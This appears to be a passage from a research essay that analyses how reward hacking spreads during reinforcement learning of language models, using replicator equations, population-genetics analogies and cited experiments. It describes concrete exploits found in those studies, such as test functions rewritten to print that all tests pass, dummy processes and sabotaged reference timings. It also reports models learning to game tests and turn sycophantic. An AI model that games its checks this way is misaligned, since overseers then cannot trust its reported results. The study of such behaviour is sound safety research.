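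Results from other training runs fit the competition account but test it less strictly. Deng and colleagues used the same reward rule and found that ordering problems from easy to hard made the exploit appear earlier. They suggest this may be because correct rollouts are scarce on hard problems. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, cheating began when honest performance levelled off in two models and when it dropped in two others. The timing doesn't establish which change caused the other, because a spreading exploit would itself reduce honest performance. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) varied the difficulty of the exploit instead of the task, and loopholes that required more reasoning steps to find took longer to spread.

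### A bonus on top of the task

In other runs with a planted word, Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of the honest task. The prompt asked for a short text that met a list of formatting rules, and the hidden word was "silver". The table shows how many steps it took for half of the outputs to earn the hidden reward.

| How the formatting rules counted | Visible reward during training | Steps to half |
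|---|---|---|
| All rules at once | Near 0, unreachable | 38 |
| Easiest rule only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the model couldn't improve at the honest task, either because the task was too hard or because the model already did it perfectly. Prime Intellect's explanation is that each update carries little information, most of it about the reward component that still varies.

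The reward was again a weighted sum, though, not pass/fail. An output can both follow the rules and contain the word, and the word adds w, the weight of the hidden part, however well the model writes. The reward gap is therefore fixed, as the first premise requires, unless including the word makes the rules harder to follow. A two-arm bandit with plain gradient would then predict the same delay in all five settings. If Prime Intellect's training divided by the standard deviation, that would explain much of the difference. When 1% of outputs contain the word, the hidden part of the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.1w. If the visible part is constant, an output with the word has an advantage of about +10 in a large group. If the visible part varies three times as much as the hidden part, the advantage falls to about +3.

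The individual numbers are uncertain because each setting has only one reported delay. The two settings with an improvable task differ by 19 steps, while the faster of them differs from the slower saturated one by only 7. In another run, Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which made every use of "silver" a violation, and reports that this encouraged the exploit further. The ban limited how far the visible reward could rise, which apparently mattered more than the penalty for breaking the rule.

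Prime Intellect concludes that hacking is least likely on tasks of moderate difficulty and more likely on tasks that are too easy. The conclusion about easy tasks does not carry over to pass/fail rewards. If a model already solves a problem every time, the exploit has no failures to replace, and training does not reinforce it because it earns the same reward of 1. If the exploit earns a bonus on top of the reward for solving the task, that bonus may be the only part of the reward that training can still increase.

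### Exploits that earn more than a correct answer

An obvious objection to a zero gap is that many scoring rules let an exploit score higher than an honest answer. A judge that likes long answers may prefer a padded correct answer to a concise one. If a program is scored on speed, returning a stored result can beat any real computation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of simple grid games for language models. In one game, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead tamper with how watered they appear. The highest possible observed score is about 55, while the highest score for actual watering is about 15, so getting better at watering cannot close the gap.

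To include such cases, let the exploit earn 1 + g. Under softmax gradient the equation becomes

d ln(x/h)/dt = learning rate × [(x − h) × f + g × x × (1 − x + h)]

The bonus term is always positive, but it is small while the exploit is rare. With h = 0.30, x = 0.01 and g = 0.1, it is about 0.001, against −0.20 from the competition term, so honest success pulls ahead at first. As failures disappear, the competition term vanishes and the bonus term remains. The exploit then starts to spread, with the pass rate already close to 100%, and the run becomes the ordinary two-arm contest with a gap of g.

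Once honest work passes every time, the sign of the reward gap between the exploit and honest work matters under GRPO, but its size hardly does. If fifteen rollouts in a group earn 1 and the exploit earns 1.01, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is tiny too, so the exploit's advantage is +3.9, the same as if the other fifteen had failed. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but this matters only for much smaller bonuses.

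It is therefore reasonable to assume a fixed gap when the score rewards the exploit more than the best honest work, at least once honest skill has stopped improving. The assumption is also reasonable for pass/fail problems that the model almost never solves and doesn't learn to solve, because the gap stays close to 1. On pass/fail problems that the model can solve or learn to solve, the gap shrinks during training, so the exploit may never take over, even though a calculation from the initial gap predicts when it will.

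## An exploit is a family of behaviours, not one arm

An automatic check that can be cheated in one way can often be cheated in several. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to look for shortcuts past each task's check. At least one model could pass 323 of the tasks (16%) by cheating, and many of these had more than one exploit. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages named after the required software. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Fixing any one of these exploits leaves the others open. Because Zhong and colleagues told the models to cheat, their audit is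 evidence of how many exploits exist, but not of how often a model in training would produce each one.

The second premise gives all the exploits on a task a single probability and a single logit. Whether this is harmless depends on the growth law and on how much the exploits differ in reward.

### Adding up the variants

Let p_i be the share of rollouts that show variant i, and r_i its expected reward. Write P for the family's total share and R for its average reward, with each variant counted in proportion to its share. If we scale time so that a type's growth rate equals its reward minus the average, adding up the replicator equations of the variants gives

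dP/dt = P × (R − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of all rollouts, including honest ones. At any given moment, then, the family grows exactly like a single arm with reward R. It keeps growing like that arm only if R stays constant, and R stays constant only if all the variants earn the same. Otherwise the better variants displace the worse ones. The share of variant i within the family, q_i = p_i/P, follows a replicator equation of its own, dq_i/dt = q_i × (r_i − R), so

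dR/dt = Σ r_i × dq_i/dt = Σ q_i × (r_i − R)²

The right-hand side is the variance in expected reward across the family's variants, so the uneven scores of a single variant that passes half the time add nothing to it. The equation is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) derive the theorem for a whole population with constant fitness values, where average fitness keeps rising until the fittest type has taken over and no variance remains.

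If honest work earns a fixed reward, the logit of P rises at a speed equal to R minus that reward. For a single arm, this speed is constant, so the arm's share follows an S-shaped logistic curve. For a family, the speed increases at a rate equal to the variance, so the takeover can happen faster than any logistic curve fitted to its early stages would predict.

The result holds only if rewards are fixed. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) shows that when a type's fitness depends on the rest of the population, average fitness changes by the variance plus a second term. That term comes from changes in the fitness values and vanishes only in special cases. GRPO creates such a dependence because it divides by a standard deviation that shifts with the mix of rollouts. Any exploit whose success depends on how well the model codes also creates one.

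Under ordinary softmax policy gradient, variants of an exploit don't behave like a single arm, even when their rewards are identical. Each variant's update depends on its own share, and dividing a family into more variants makes each one rarer. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the speed of a takeover includes an extra factor, the sum of the squared shares within one family plus the same sum for the competing family. For a single exploit against a single honest approach, this factor is 2. For 20 equally common exploits against 50 equally common honest approaches, it is 1/20 + 1/50 = 0.07, so the exploits as a group spread about 29 times more slowly from the same total share.

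In the same equations, however, when exploits earn more than honest work, whichever exploit began most common comes to dominate the others. The same happens among equally rewarded correct answers, while honest approaches even out. In the example, even the slightest initial lead for one exploit would eventually raise the factor from 0.07 to about 1. As the factor rises, the takeover speeds up, even though no exploit is better than another.

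### A common failure and a rare success

Suppose 30% of rollouts rewrite the tests in a way that passes 2% of the time, and one rollout in 100,000 rewrites them in a way that always passes. The remaining 70% are honest and pass 30% of the time. The rewards stay fixed, and the shares follow the replicator equation.

| Time | Failing rewrites | Working rewrites | Honest work | All rewrites | Average reward of rewrites |
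|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.001% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.04% | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0.39 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 34.0% | 65.6% | 34.4% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 94.5% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 1.00 |

Counted together, attempts to rewrite the tests fall from 30% to a low of 3.9% just before t = 10, then rise to 94.5% by t = 20. The working variant's share rises throughout, growing more than a thousandfold while the total is falling. The total starts to rise when the average reward of a rewrite passes 0.30, the reward of honest work.

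No single arm reproduces this. An arm that starts at 30% shrinks to 0.16% by t = 20 if it always earns the family's initial average of 0.02, and reaches 50% at t = 1.2 if it always earns 1. The rewrites reach 50% at about t = 15.9, a delay that follows from the frequency of the working variant alone. An initial hacking rate that includes failed attempts is therefore the wrong p0 for the delay formulas. This may be one reason *SimHack* found that initial rates did not determine the order in which models took up the exploit.

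Plain softmax gradient also produces a dip, but the return takes far longer. In the same time units (steps multiplied by the learning rate), failing rewrites take about 48 units to fall from 30% to 4%, and the working variant then takes well over 100,000 units to reach 50%. It is slow because it is rare and because it loses probability during the dip, when reinforcing honest work takes probability away from every behaviour that is not growing as fast. If a real run shows a dip and a quick return under an algorithm close to plain gradient, the working variant was probably much more common than one in 100,000, or something else raised its probability.

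### Wu and Tang's three phases

Wu and Tang's runs on medium and hard LeetCode problems look much like the example. Both models, each run with five random seeds, went from failed rewriting to honest solving to successful rewriting. Failed rewrites, which earned only the reward for compiling, were common for roughly the first 10 steps. Honest attempts then dominated until about step 25, when rewriting returned in a form that worked.

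The early rewrites failed because they contained real tests, which the models wrote themselves. At step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a program to decide whether two strings are one edit apart. It then added a test that wrongly required the answer "no" for "abc" and "abdc", which differ by one inserted letter, and its program failed that test. By step 100, the test function only printed a message that all tests pass.

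Wu and Tang suggest that the retreat to honest solving refined the models' understanding of what counts as a passable output, and that this made a better exploit possible. The replicator example suggests a simpler explanation, in which the working rewrite was there from the start but too rare to notice. Honest solving became common for a while because it did better than failed rewrites, and the working rewrite then spread because it earned more than anything else.

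The simpler explanation is preferable for two reasons. Printing a message takes no skill at solving programming problems, so it is hard to see what the models needed to learn from solving them. Also, if the retreat were useful practice, limiting the honest successes that training could reinforce should have delayed the working exploit. Wu and Tang limited them with reward caps, and the exploit arrived sooner.

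The working rewrite seems to have developed from the failed exploit in the early programs. In the step-5 examples that Wu and Tang print, one from each model, the test function already ends by printing that all tests pass. Deleting the assertions above that line turns the failed exploit into the working one.

Selection can only act on what the model samples, though, so the working rewrite can't have been too rare. Wu and Tang sampled 256 programs per step, or 6,400 in 25 steps. A variant with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear by then only about 6% of the time, so it could not account for a return near step 25 in ten separate runs. At one in 2,000, it would appear by step 25 in all ten runs about two-thirds of the time. If 30% of early rollouts rewrote the tests, only one rewrite in 600 would need to leave out its assertions to reach that rate. That seems plausible for models this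 small, which often write incomplete code.

Another of Wu and Tang's measurements is consistent with such a supply. They gave the copies of both models trained without the loophole write access during testing only. Phi-4-mini hacked in 2.5% of its attempts and Llama-3.2-3B in 1.9%. If even a small part of these rewrites worked, the variant was common enough for selection to act on it quickly. But these models had already practised honest solving, so we can't tell from these figures whether that practice made working rewrites more or less common.

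Sampling from the untrained models would be a more direct test. If one program in 2,000 contains a working rewrite, 10,000 samples should contain about five. Another test would be to measure the working variant's share of the few rewrites that remain during the retreat. In the replicator example, the working variant makes up 0.4% of all rewrites at t = 5, 38% at t = 10 and 81% at t = 12, so its share rises steadily from the start. If honest practice created the working variant, its share should start to rise only after the retreat has begun.

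The opening phase ends at about step 10, which may partly reflect the training schedule. Wu and Tang used a 10-step warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value, so little could change in the earliest steps whatever the rewards were.

### Competing mutations and soft sweeps

Population genetics has a theory for several advantageous types that spread at once. In an asexual population, two beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals can't combine in one descendant, so their lineages compete. A mutation that is spreading can then die out because a fitter one overtakes it. Geneticists call this clonal interference, and Gerrish and Lenski analysed it in 1998.

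Wu and Tang's phases fit this description fairly well if we treat honest solving as the mutation that spreads early and loses later. The theory also explains why honest success slows an exploit without stopping it. In the replicator example, the working rewrite would reach a share of one half at t = 11.7 if it competed only with failing rewrites. Honest work raises the average that the working rewrite has to beat, which delays that point to about t = 15.9.

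The theory of soft sweeps covers a different case, in which the same advantage has several origins. In a hard sweep, every carrier of the successful mutation inherits it from one original copy, whereas in a soft sweep the carriers inherit it from several. *Soft sweeps* (Hermisson and Pennings, 2005) studies adaptation from variants already in the population before they became useful. *Soft Sweeps II* (Pennings and Hermisson, 2006) studies mutations that keep arising during the sweep. *Population genomics of rapid adaptation by soft selective sweeps* (Messer and Petrov, 2013) reports that most well-known examples of rapid molecular adaptation show signs of soft sweeps.

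A working rewrite that was rare but present before training corresponds to Hermisson and Pennings's case. The theory of recurrent mutation applies too, because a model can produce an exploit afresh at any step. Pennings and Hermisson find that the outcome depends mainly on twice the population size multiplied by the mutation rate, and hardly at all on the strength of selection. Soft sweeps are rare when this number is below 0.01, and nearly all sweeps are soft when it is above 1. With rollouts per step as the population size and p0 as the mutation rate, the running example (512 rollouts, one exploit in a thousand) gives about 1. Wu and Tang's 256 rollouts with one working rewrite in 2,000 give about 0.26, a value at which both kinds of sweep occur.

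These numbers are only a rough guide. In Pennings and Hermisson's model, each generation replaces the whole population, while a policy update keeps most of the old policy and adds a little from each batch. More separate discoveries can therefore contribute before an exploit takes over, so sweeps in training are probably softer than the formula predicts.

The difference between hard and soft sweeps should be visible in the text of the exploits. When a mutation spreads from a single individual, that individual's neighbouring DNA spreads with it, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Policy gradient similarly raises the probability of a rewarded rollout's entire text, including variable names and comments unrelated to the reward. An exploit that spread from one rollout should therefore keep much of that rollout's wording, while copies of an exploit that spread from dozens should have little in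 common beyond the part that exploits the checker.

In a population, only chance afterwards changes the proportions of equally good variants, whereas the softmax gradient favours the more common one. A soft sweep therefore tends to become a hard one as training continues. A penalty for moving away from the reference model, or a bonus for varied outputs, would counteract this.

*Countdown-Code* provides some evidence on how concentrated exploits become. It sorts the hacks of two Qwen2.5 models by type, such as removing a check, changing the target or altering the input. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while the 7-billion-parameter model had first learned from examples that included hacks. The two favoured different strategies, one attacking the evaluator and the other making the problem easier. The larger model hacked 96.3% of the time when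 it always chose its most likely next token, but 85.0% when it sampled at random. The smaller model's rate barely changed. *Countdown-Code* takes the larger model's drop as a sign that it had collapsed onto one stereotyped hack taught by the examples. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size, and a high rate under the most likely choices doesn't by itself show that all the hacks are alike.

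### New variants from old parts

The analogy with asexual populations is weakest where variants can combine. Two rollouts with different useful features both change the same parameters, and a later rollout can contain both features. Wu and Tang's working exploit combined the habit of rewriting the test function with a message that already appeared at the end of the failed versions, so it may have arisen in a similar way. If so, the failed rewrites competed with the working one and were also its main source. A retreat from rewriting would then have left fewer failed rewrites for it to arise from, which is the opposite of the useful practice that Wu and Tang propose.

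*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation to split the change in a trait's average value in a population into the effect of selection, which is the covariance between the trait and fitness, and the effect of mutation. The paper shows that average fitness is certain to rise only when mutation rates are very low.

Mutation can slow an exploit family's improvement. At t = 10 in the replicator example, the variance within the family is about 0.23, so the average reward of a rewrite rises by about 0.23 per unit of time. If the model copies working rewrites imperfectly, and they turn into failing ones at a rate of 0.1, that increase falls by about 0.04, to about 0.19.

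Mutation can also remove the limit on an exploit family's reward. The paper shows that without mutation, average fitness stops rising once the population consists of the fittest types that were present at the start. A model that composes new exploits can surpass the best one it started with, and p0 measured before training gives no information about variants that only later become likely.

The probability of a variant also depends on what the model has read. KernelBench, one of the benchmarks that Zhong and colleagues attacked, scores a program by its speed relative to a reference program. An agent that could read the checker's source code slowed down the reference instead of speeding up its own program, and the checker reported a 93,862-fold speedup. Agents with access to the source used this exploit twice, while agents without access never used it in 49 attempts. Reading the files around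 a task is also useful in honest work, so a model could learn to do it during training and become more likely to find such an exploit before any version of it has earned a reward.

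## Shared parameters carry an exploit from one prompt to another

Under the third premise, every prompt has its own bandit, so an exploit has to be discovered and reinforced separately on each problem. This is hard to believe given how few times training visits each problem. In the main set of runs behind *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues trained on 992 LeetCode problems, by default with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts for each, so one pass through the problems takes 62 steps. The runs with the larger model, Qwen3-4B, lasted about 190 steps on average, or about three visits to each problem. If an exploit starts at one rollout in a thousand, the 48 rollouts from three visits contain it on fewer than 5% of the problems. With separate bandits, an exploit that rare could never reach half of all rollouts in such a run, and even a common one would have only three updates per problem to take over.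 Yet hacking reached half of all rollouts under most of the training recipes Deng and colleagues tested on this model.

### What one update does to another prompt

Suppose that training updates the parameters θ on a single rollout y from prompt x, with learning rate η and advantage A. The policy-gradient rule moves the parameters by

Δθ = η × A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Now take some other output y' at another prompt x'. If the step is small, the change in its log-probability is the step multiplied by the slope of that log-probability:

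Δ log π(y' | x') ≈ η × A × ⟨∇ log π(y | x), ∇ log π(y' | x')⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive when the changes that make y more likely also tend to make y' more likely. The approximation leaves out terms in the square of the learning rate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) includes these terms in its version of the formula for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

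In a table of separate bandits, the probability of y depends only on the numbers stored for x, and that of y' only on those stored for x'. Every term in the inner product then has a zero factor, so an update on y leaves the probability of y' unchanged. In a neural network, the same parameters produce both outputs, and the inner product is almost never exactly zero. The formula applies even if the model has never sampled y', so an exploit can become more likely on a prompt where no rollout has contained it.

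*Harmony in Diversity* (2026) points out that a GRPO group's effects on other prompts generally don't cancel, even though the advantages within the group sum to zero. The effects would cancel if every rollout in the group had the same inner product with y', but an exploit and a failed honest program usually have different ones. For the same reason, a group without any exploit can shift the exploit's probability in a network when some of its honest programs pass and others fail. Such a group leaves the two-arm bandit unchanged.

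### A hundred easy problems and one hard one

Suppose that an exploit is easy to find on 100 prompts, while on one further prompt it starts at p0 = 0.000001. On each easy prompt, the prompt's own updates raise the exploit's logit by 6, enough to take it from 5% of rollouts to about 95%. Suppose also that 2% of each rise carries over to the hard prompt. The hard prompt's logit then rises by

100 × 0.02 × 6 = 12

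The log-odds of the exploit on the hard prompt rise from −13.8 to −1.8, or a frequency of about 0.14. Without transfer, the exploit would take about 62,500 visits to that prompt to appear, on average, with 16 rollouts per visit. After transfer, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one exploit 91% of the time.

The result is very sensitive to the 2%. At 1%, the exploit's frequency on the hard prompt ends at 0.04%, and at 3% it ends at 98%. Two models that look equally safe on the hard prompt before training could end up with very different exploit frequencies because they differ in transfer, which counting initial exploits would not reveal.

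The calculation also assumes that the 2% stays constant throughout the run. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives some support for this. It finds that the matrix of gradient inner products (the neural tangent kernel) changes while a language model is fine-tuned, but its direction stays fairly stable. Reinforcement learning that replaces one behaviour with another may well change that direction more.

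The simple sum also assumes, less obviously, that the easy prompts barely affect one another. If they also pass 2% of their rises to each other, each one gets almost twice as much from the other 99 as from its own updates. Only about 2 of its total rise of 6 then comes from its own updates, so the hard prompt gains about 4 instead of 12, and its exploit ends at 0.006%. The hard prompt's odds still grow more than fiftyfold, but the easy prompts help it less than the simple sum suggests because they stop learning from the exploit once it has taken over on them.

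### A comparison with migration

Migration is the closest analogue of transfer in population genetics. Migrants from a continent where a mutation has spread can bring it to an island where it never arose. Both processes let a type grow where local selection had nothing to act on, and both make the local p0 a poor predictor of the local delay.

Unlike migration, transfer multiplies the exploit's odds, because it adds to the logit. If migrants from a continent where 95% carry the mutation replace 2% of an island's population, about 1.9% of the islanders carry it at once, however rare it was before. A single easy prompt in the example adds 0.12 to the hard prompt's logit, which raises the exploit's frequency there from 0.0001% to 0.00011%. Many such contributions have to accumulate before anyone could notice. Multiplying also leaves a probability of exactly zero unchanged, as *Can GRPO Help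 LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) derives for the optimum of the training objective.

Migration can only move an island's allele frequency towards the continent's, whereas transfer from several prompts can add up, so that an exploit gains more on another prompt than it did on any one of them. Transfer can also be negative, with training on one prompt making the exploit less likely on another.

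### Prompts where the exploit fails

An exploit that works on some prompts and fails on others gets pushed in both directions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, work out the part of the effect that comes from the same wrong answer on different prompts. Each prompt contributes an amount proportional to

strength of coupling × probability of the exploit there × (exploit's reward there − pass rate there)

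The last factor is positive on prompts where the checker accepts the exploit and negative where it rejects it. When the couplings, exploit probabilities and pass rates are the same across prompts, the sum of the contributions is proportional to u − V, where u is the share of prompts on which the exploit works and V is the average pass rate.

When the pass rate is 40%, an exploit that works on 60% of prompts has its probability pushed up on all of them, including those where it earns nothing. If an exploit works on only 20%, updates from the other prompts push its probability down even where it always passes. The reward gap on a single prompt, which determines the outcome in the two-arm bandit, therefore matters less than the average gap across related prompts. As the pass rate rises during training, an exploit has to work on a larger share of prompts to keep becoming more common.

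Li and colleagues tested this on a network small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. It had about 100,000 parameters and learned to multiply single digits, with 64 problems as prompts. Each checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem, so all checkers made the same number of errors. Some accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, while others accepted a different one on each. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong on average.

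When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the starting value. The difference was much clearer with GRPO in groups of 8, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one. It switched from falling to rising when about 27% of the problems shared the same wrong answer.

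To check that shared parameters caused the difference, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the trained network. All copies started from the same parameters and took the same number of steps. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference, and even the wrong answer accepted on every problem became less likely. This is the most direct evidence against the third premise, because only the sharing of parameters changed.

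The experiment differs greatly from a case in which a language model overwrites its tests. The exploit was a fixed two-digit string that Li and colleagues planted through supervised training, and at large step sizes even a wrong answer accepted on only one problem could become more common. Their formula for the direction of the cross-prompt change also leaves out a part of the effect about as large as the part it describes. Its sign matched that of the exact change in 93% of the averages over prompts, but in only 70% of individual cases.

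One of their measurements helps explain why exploits spread so easily between prompts. The gradients for a wrong answer that was accepted on every problem had an average cosine of 0.29 between different problems, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. For correct answers, the cosine was 0.03. Reinforcing the shared wrong answer on one problem therefore made it more likely on the others, while reinforcing a correct answer did little to make correct answers more likely elsewhere.

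Test rewriting probably has the same advantage. A function that only prints a success message is the same on every LeetCode problem, while an algorithm for one problem may be useless on the next. This would explain why the exploit displaced honest work in Wu and Tang's runs even on problems that the model could have learned to solve. Honest success and the exploit compete on each prompt, as in the three-arm model, but training on the other prompts strengthens the exploit more.

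### The best-paid behaviour can lose

Shared parameters also undermine the guarantee that the policy eventually settles on the arm with the highest reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies bandits in which each arm's logit is a weighted sum of its fixed features, with weights shared by all the arms, rather than a separate parameter. This is the simplest form of generalization, since changing one weight changes the logit of every arm with that feature.

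In one of their examples, four arms share two weights, a and b:

| Arm's reward | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's logit | −2b | b | −a | 2a |

Suppose b is large, so the arm worth 8 has nearly all the probability. Making the best arm more likely requires lowering b, which takes probability from the arm worth 8. At first, nearly all of that probability goes to the arms worth 7 and 6, because the best arm is far rarer than either. The average reward falls, so the gradient raises b again. Training never reaches the best arm, even though the gradients are exact.

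If the second and third arms swap features, gradient ascent with a suitable step size reaches the best arm from any starting point. Lin and colleagues find that the outcome depends on whether some choice of weights ranks all the arms in order of reward. If one does, training with a small enough step size is certain to find the best arm. In the first example, no choice of a and b produces that ranking.

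Here the arms of a single bandit share parameters, but behaviours on different prompts can compete for the same parameters in the same way. An exploit might therefore stay rare even though it earns the highest reward, because the parameter changes that favour it would first favour something worse, such as a failing rewrite. A real network also changes its features as it learns, so neither the trap nor the guarantee applies to it directly. A positive reward gap therefore only tends to produce a takeover, and that tendency depends on how the network represents its options.

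### Learning the coupling from earlier runs

Nobody can compute all the gradient inner products for a large training run in advance, so Deng and colleagues' simulator in *SimHack* estimates the coupling from past runs. For each prompt, it tracks the shares of correct, hacking and other rollouts. At each simulated step, it samples rollouts according to these shares, scores each one relative to others from the same prompt, as GRPO does, and uses the scores to adjust the shares on all prompts, including those not in the batch.

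The adjustment applies to the logit of each behaviour relative to "other" rollouts. Write Δ for the distance that training has moved such a logit on one prompt since the start. Without a smoothing term that Deng and colleagues add, the rule is

new Δ = (1 + η × m) × old Δ + η × b

The multiplicative term, m, strengthens or weakens a change that has already begun, while the additive term, b, can start one, so b produces the transfer in the example with 100 easy prompts. Both depend on which rollouts the current batch contains. Each combination of prompt and behaviour has one list of numbers for its influence on others and another for its sensitivity to them, and the simulator computes m and b from inner products of these lists. This calculation has the same form as the gradient formula, but uses short lists fitted to data instead of gradients with billions of entries. In the gradient formula,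 influence is symmetric to first order, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves for a single step, but the simulator also allows one-way influence.

The 325 runs contain more than 19 million rollouts and cover two loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the program but didn't show it, so the model could write its own test function. In the other 20, the prompt asked for minimal code and showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward just by passing those tests.

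For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B with the same training recipe. They then used it to predict the onset for eight Qwen3-4B recipes, which differed in problem order, number of rollouts and learning rate. The simulator could use samples from the untrained Qwen3-4B but no data from its training. For comparison, they also estimated the onset for each recipe from five real runs, and checked both methods against five other real runs of that recipe.

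| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes | Loss for the early-onset estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 | 0.079 |
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.083 |

The simulator did better partly because the onset varies so much between identical runs that a median of five is noisy, while the simulator averages over 100 simulated runs. Both methods also had zero error on the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because its runs never reached 50% and the scoring rule then sets the onset to the last step. Without that recipe, the errors would be about 13% for the simulator and 27% for the five real runs. The simulator was hardly better than five real runs overall at estimating early onset, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached 50%, and it was clearly worse for the recipe with 32 rollouts per prompt.

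Still, the dynamics learned from a model with 0.6 billion parameters carried over to one almost seven times as large, which suggests that the coupling depends largely on the problems and the exploit, at least within one model family.

The order of the problems clearly affects when hacking begins. In a model with separate bandits, reordering them would only change when the exploit starts to take over on each problem. With transfer, it also changes which problems influence the rest, and how early. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings that it predicted would delay hacking, then ran them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orderings, including a random one and the easy-to-hard one, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before then. Across all eight orderings, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

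Transfer may also be one reason why the initial hacking rate did not determine the order of onsets. Suppose that two models both use an exploit in 0.1% of rollouts, but one uses it equally on all problems and the other uses it in 10% of rollouts on one problem in a hundred. Under plain policy gradient without transfer, the exploit takes over on the second model's few susceptible problems about 76 times sooner than on any problem in the first model. With transfer, training on those problems can then raise the exploit's logit on the rest. Both models have the same average rate, so a simulator needs separate shares for each prompt to account for this difference.

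The simulator repairs the population model by adding a network of influences between the prompts' populations of behaviours. Within each population, higher-scoring behaviours still spread. Because the simulator learns the influences separately for each prompt, it can make predictions only for recipes that draw on the same pool of problems. It also puts every exploit in one category, which for the first loophole includes failed attempts to rewrite the tests, so it can't track how a working variant displaces failing ones. Deng and colleagues don't report how well the simulator does with transfer switched off, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the onset is due to transfer.

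### How far exploits travel

Within one set of LeetCode problems, the same exploit usually works on all of them. Transfer to different tasks varies more. *Countdown-Code* trained models on an arithmetic puzzle in which they could edit the checker, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. GPT-5-nano judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits.

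| Model | Exploits on HumanEval before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after supervised training) | 17% |

For the first two models, the increase includes the effect of supervised training on examples of which 1.2% were hacks, but for Qwen3-8B the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the rates after training were 10% to 14%. These are percentages of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they would also rise if a model got worse at solving problems honestly. The judge had moderate to substantial agreement with human annotators.

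The exploit also changed form between tasks. On the puzzle, the models that had seen hacks in supervised training learned to replace the checker, while on HumanEval they mostly returned the answers that the visible tests expected. *Countdown-Code* concludes that models generalize a disposition to exploit rewards instead of a particular technique. The gradient formula allows for this, because two outputs can share much of their gradient without sharing any text. The population model is harder to reconcile with this change, because its migrants arrive as copies of individuals in the population they left.

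Transfer can also occur between different kinds of exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user to earn reward) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The two increases are similar in percentage points, but the logit rises by 0.9 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. When starting rates differ this much, the logit is the better measure of transfer because a shared update acts on the logit.

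*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, reports a much weaker result. It describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed checker's score and a secure checker's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of the gap's growth came from honest but faulty programs that passed by luck.

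EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models could find the new exploits equally well, but the training had changed GPT-OSS's unprompted behavior more. EleutherAI suspects this is also why Qwen learned so slowly under reinforcement learning.

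That can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues easily got two smaller Qwen 3 models to hack. Their exploits worked on every problem in the set, whereas each exploit in EleutherAI's collection worked on only about one problem in 26, if the types were equally common. By Li and colleagues' reasoning, training on other prompts does little to reinforce such an exploit, and makes it less likely when the model tries it on a problem with a different flaw and fails. Both the model family and the design of the problems probably contributed. Training Qwen 3 on EleutherAI's problems with only one type of exploit would help separate their effects.

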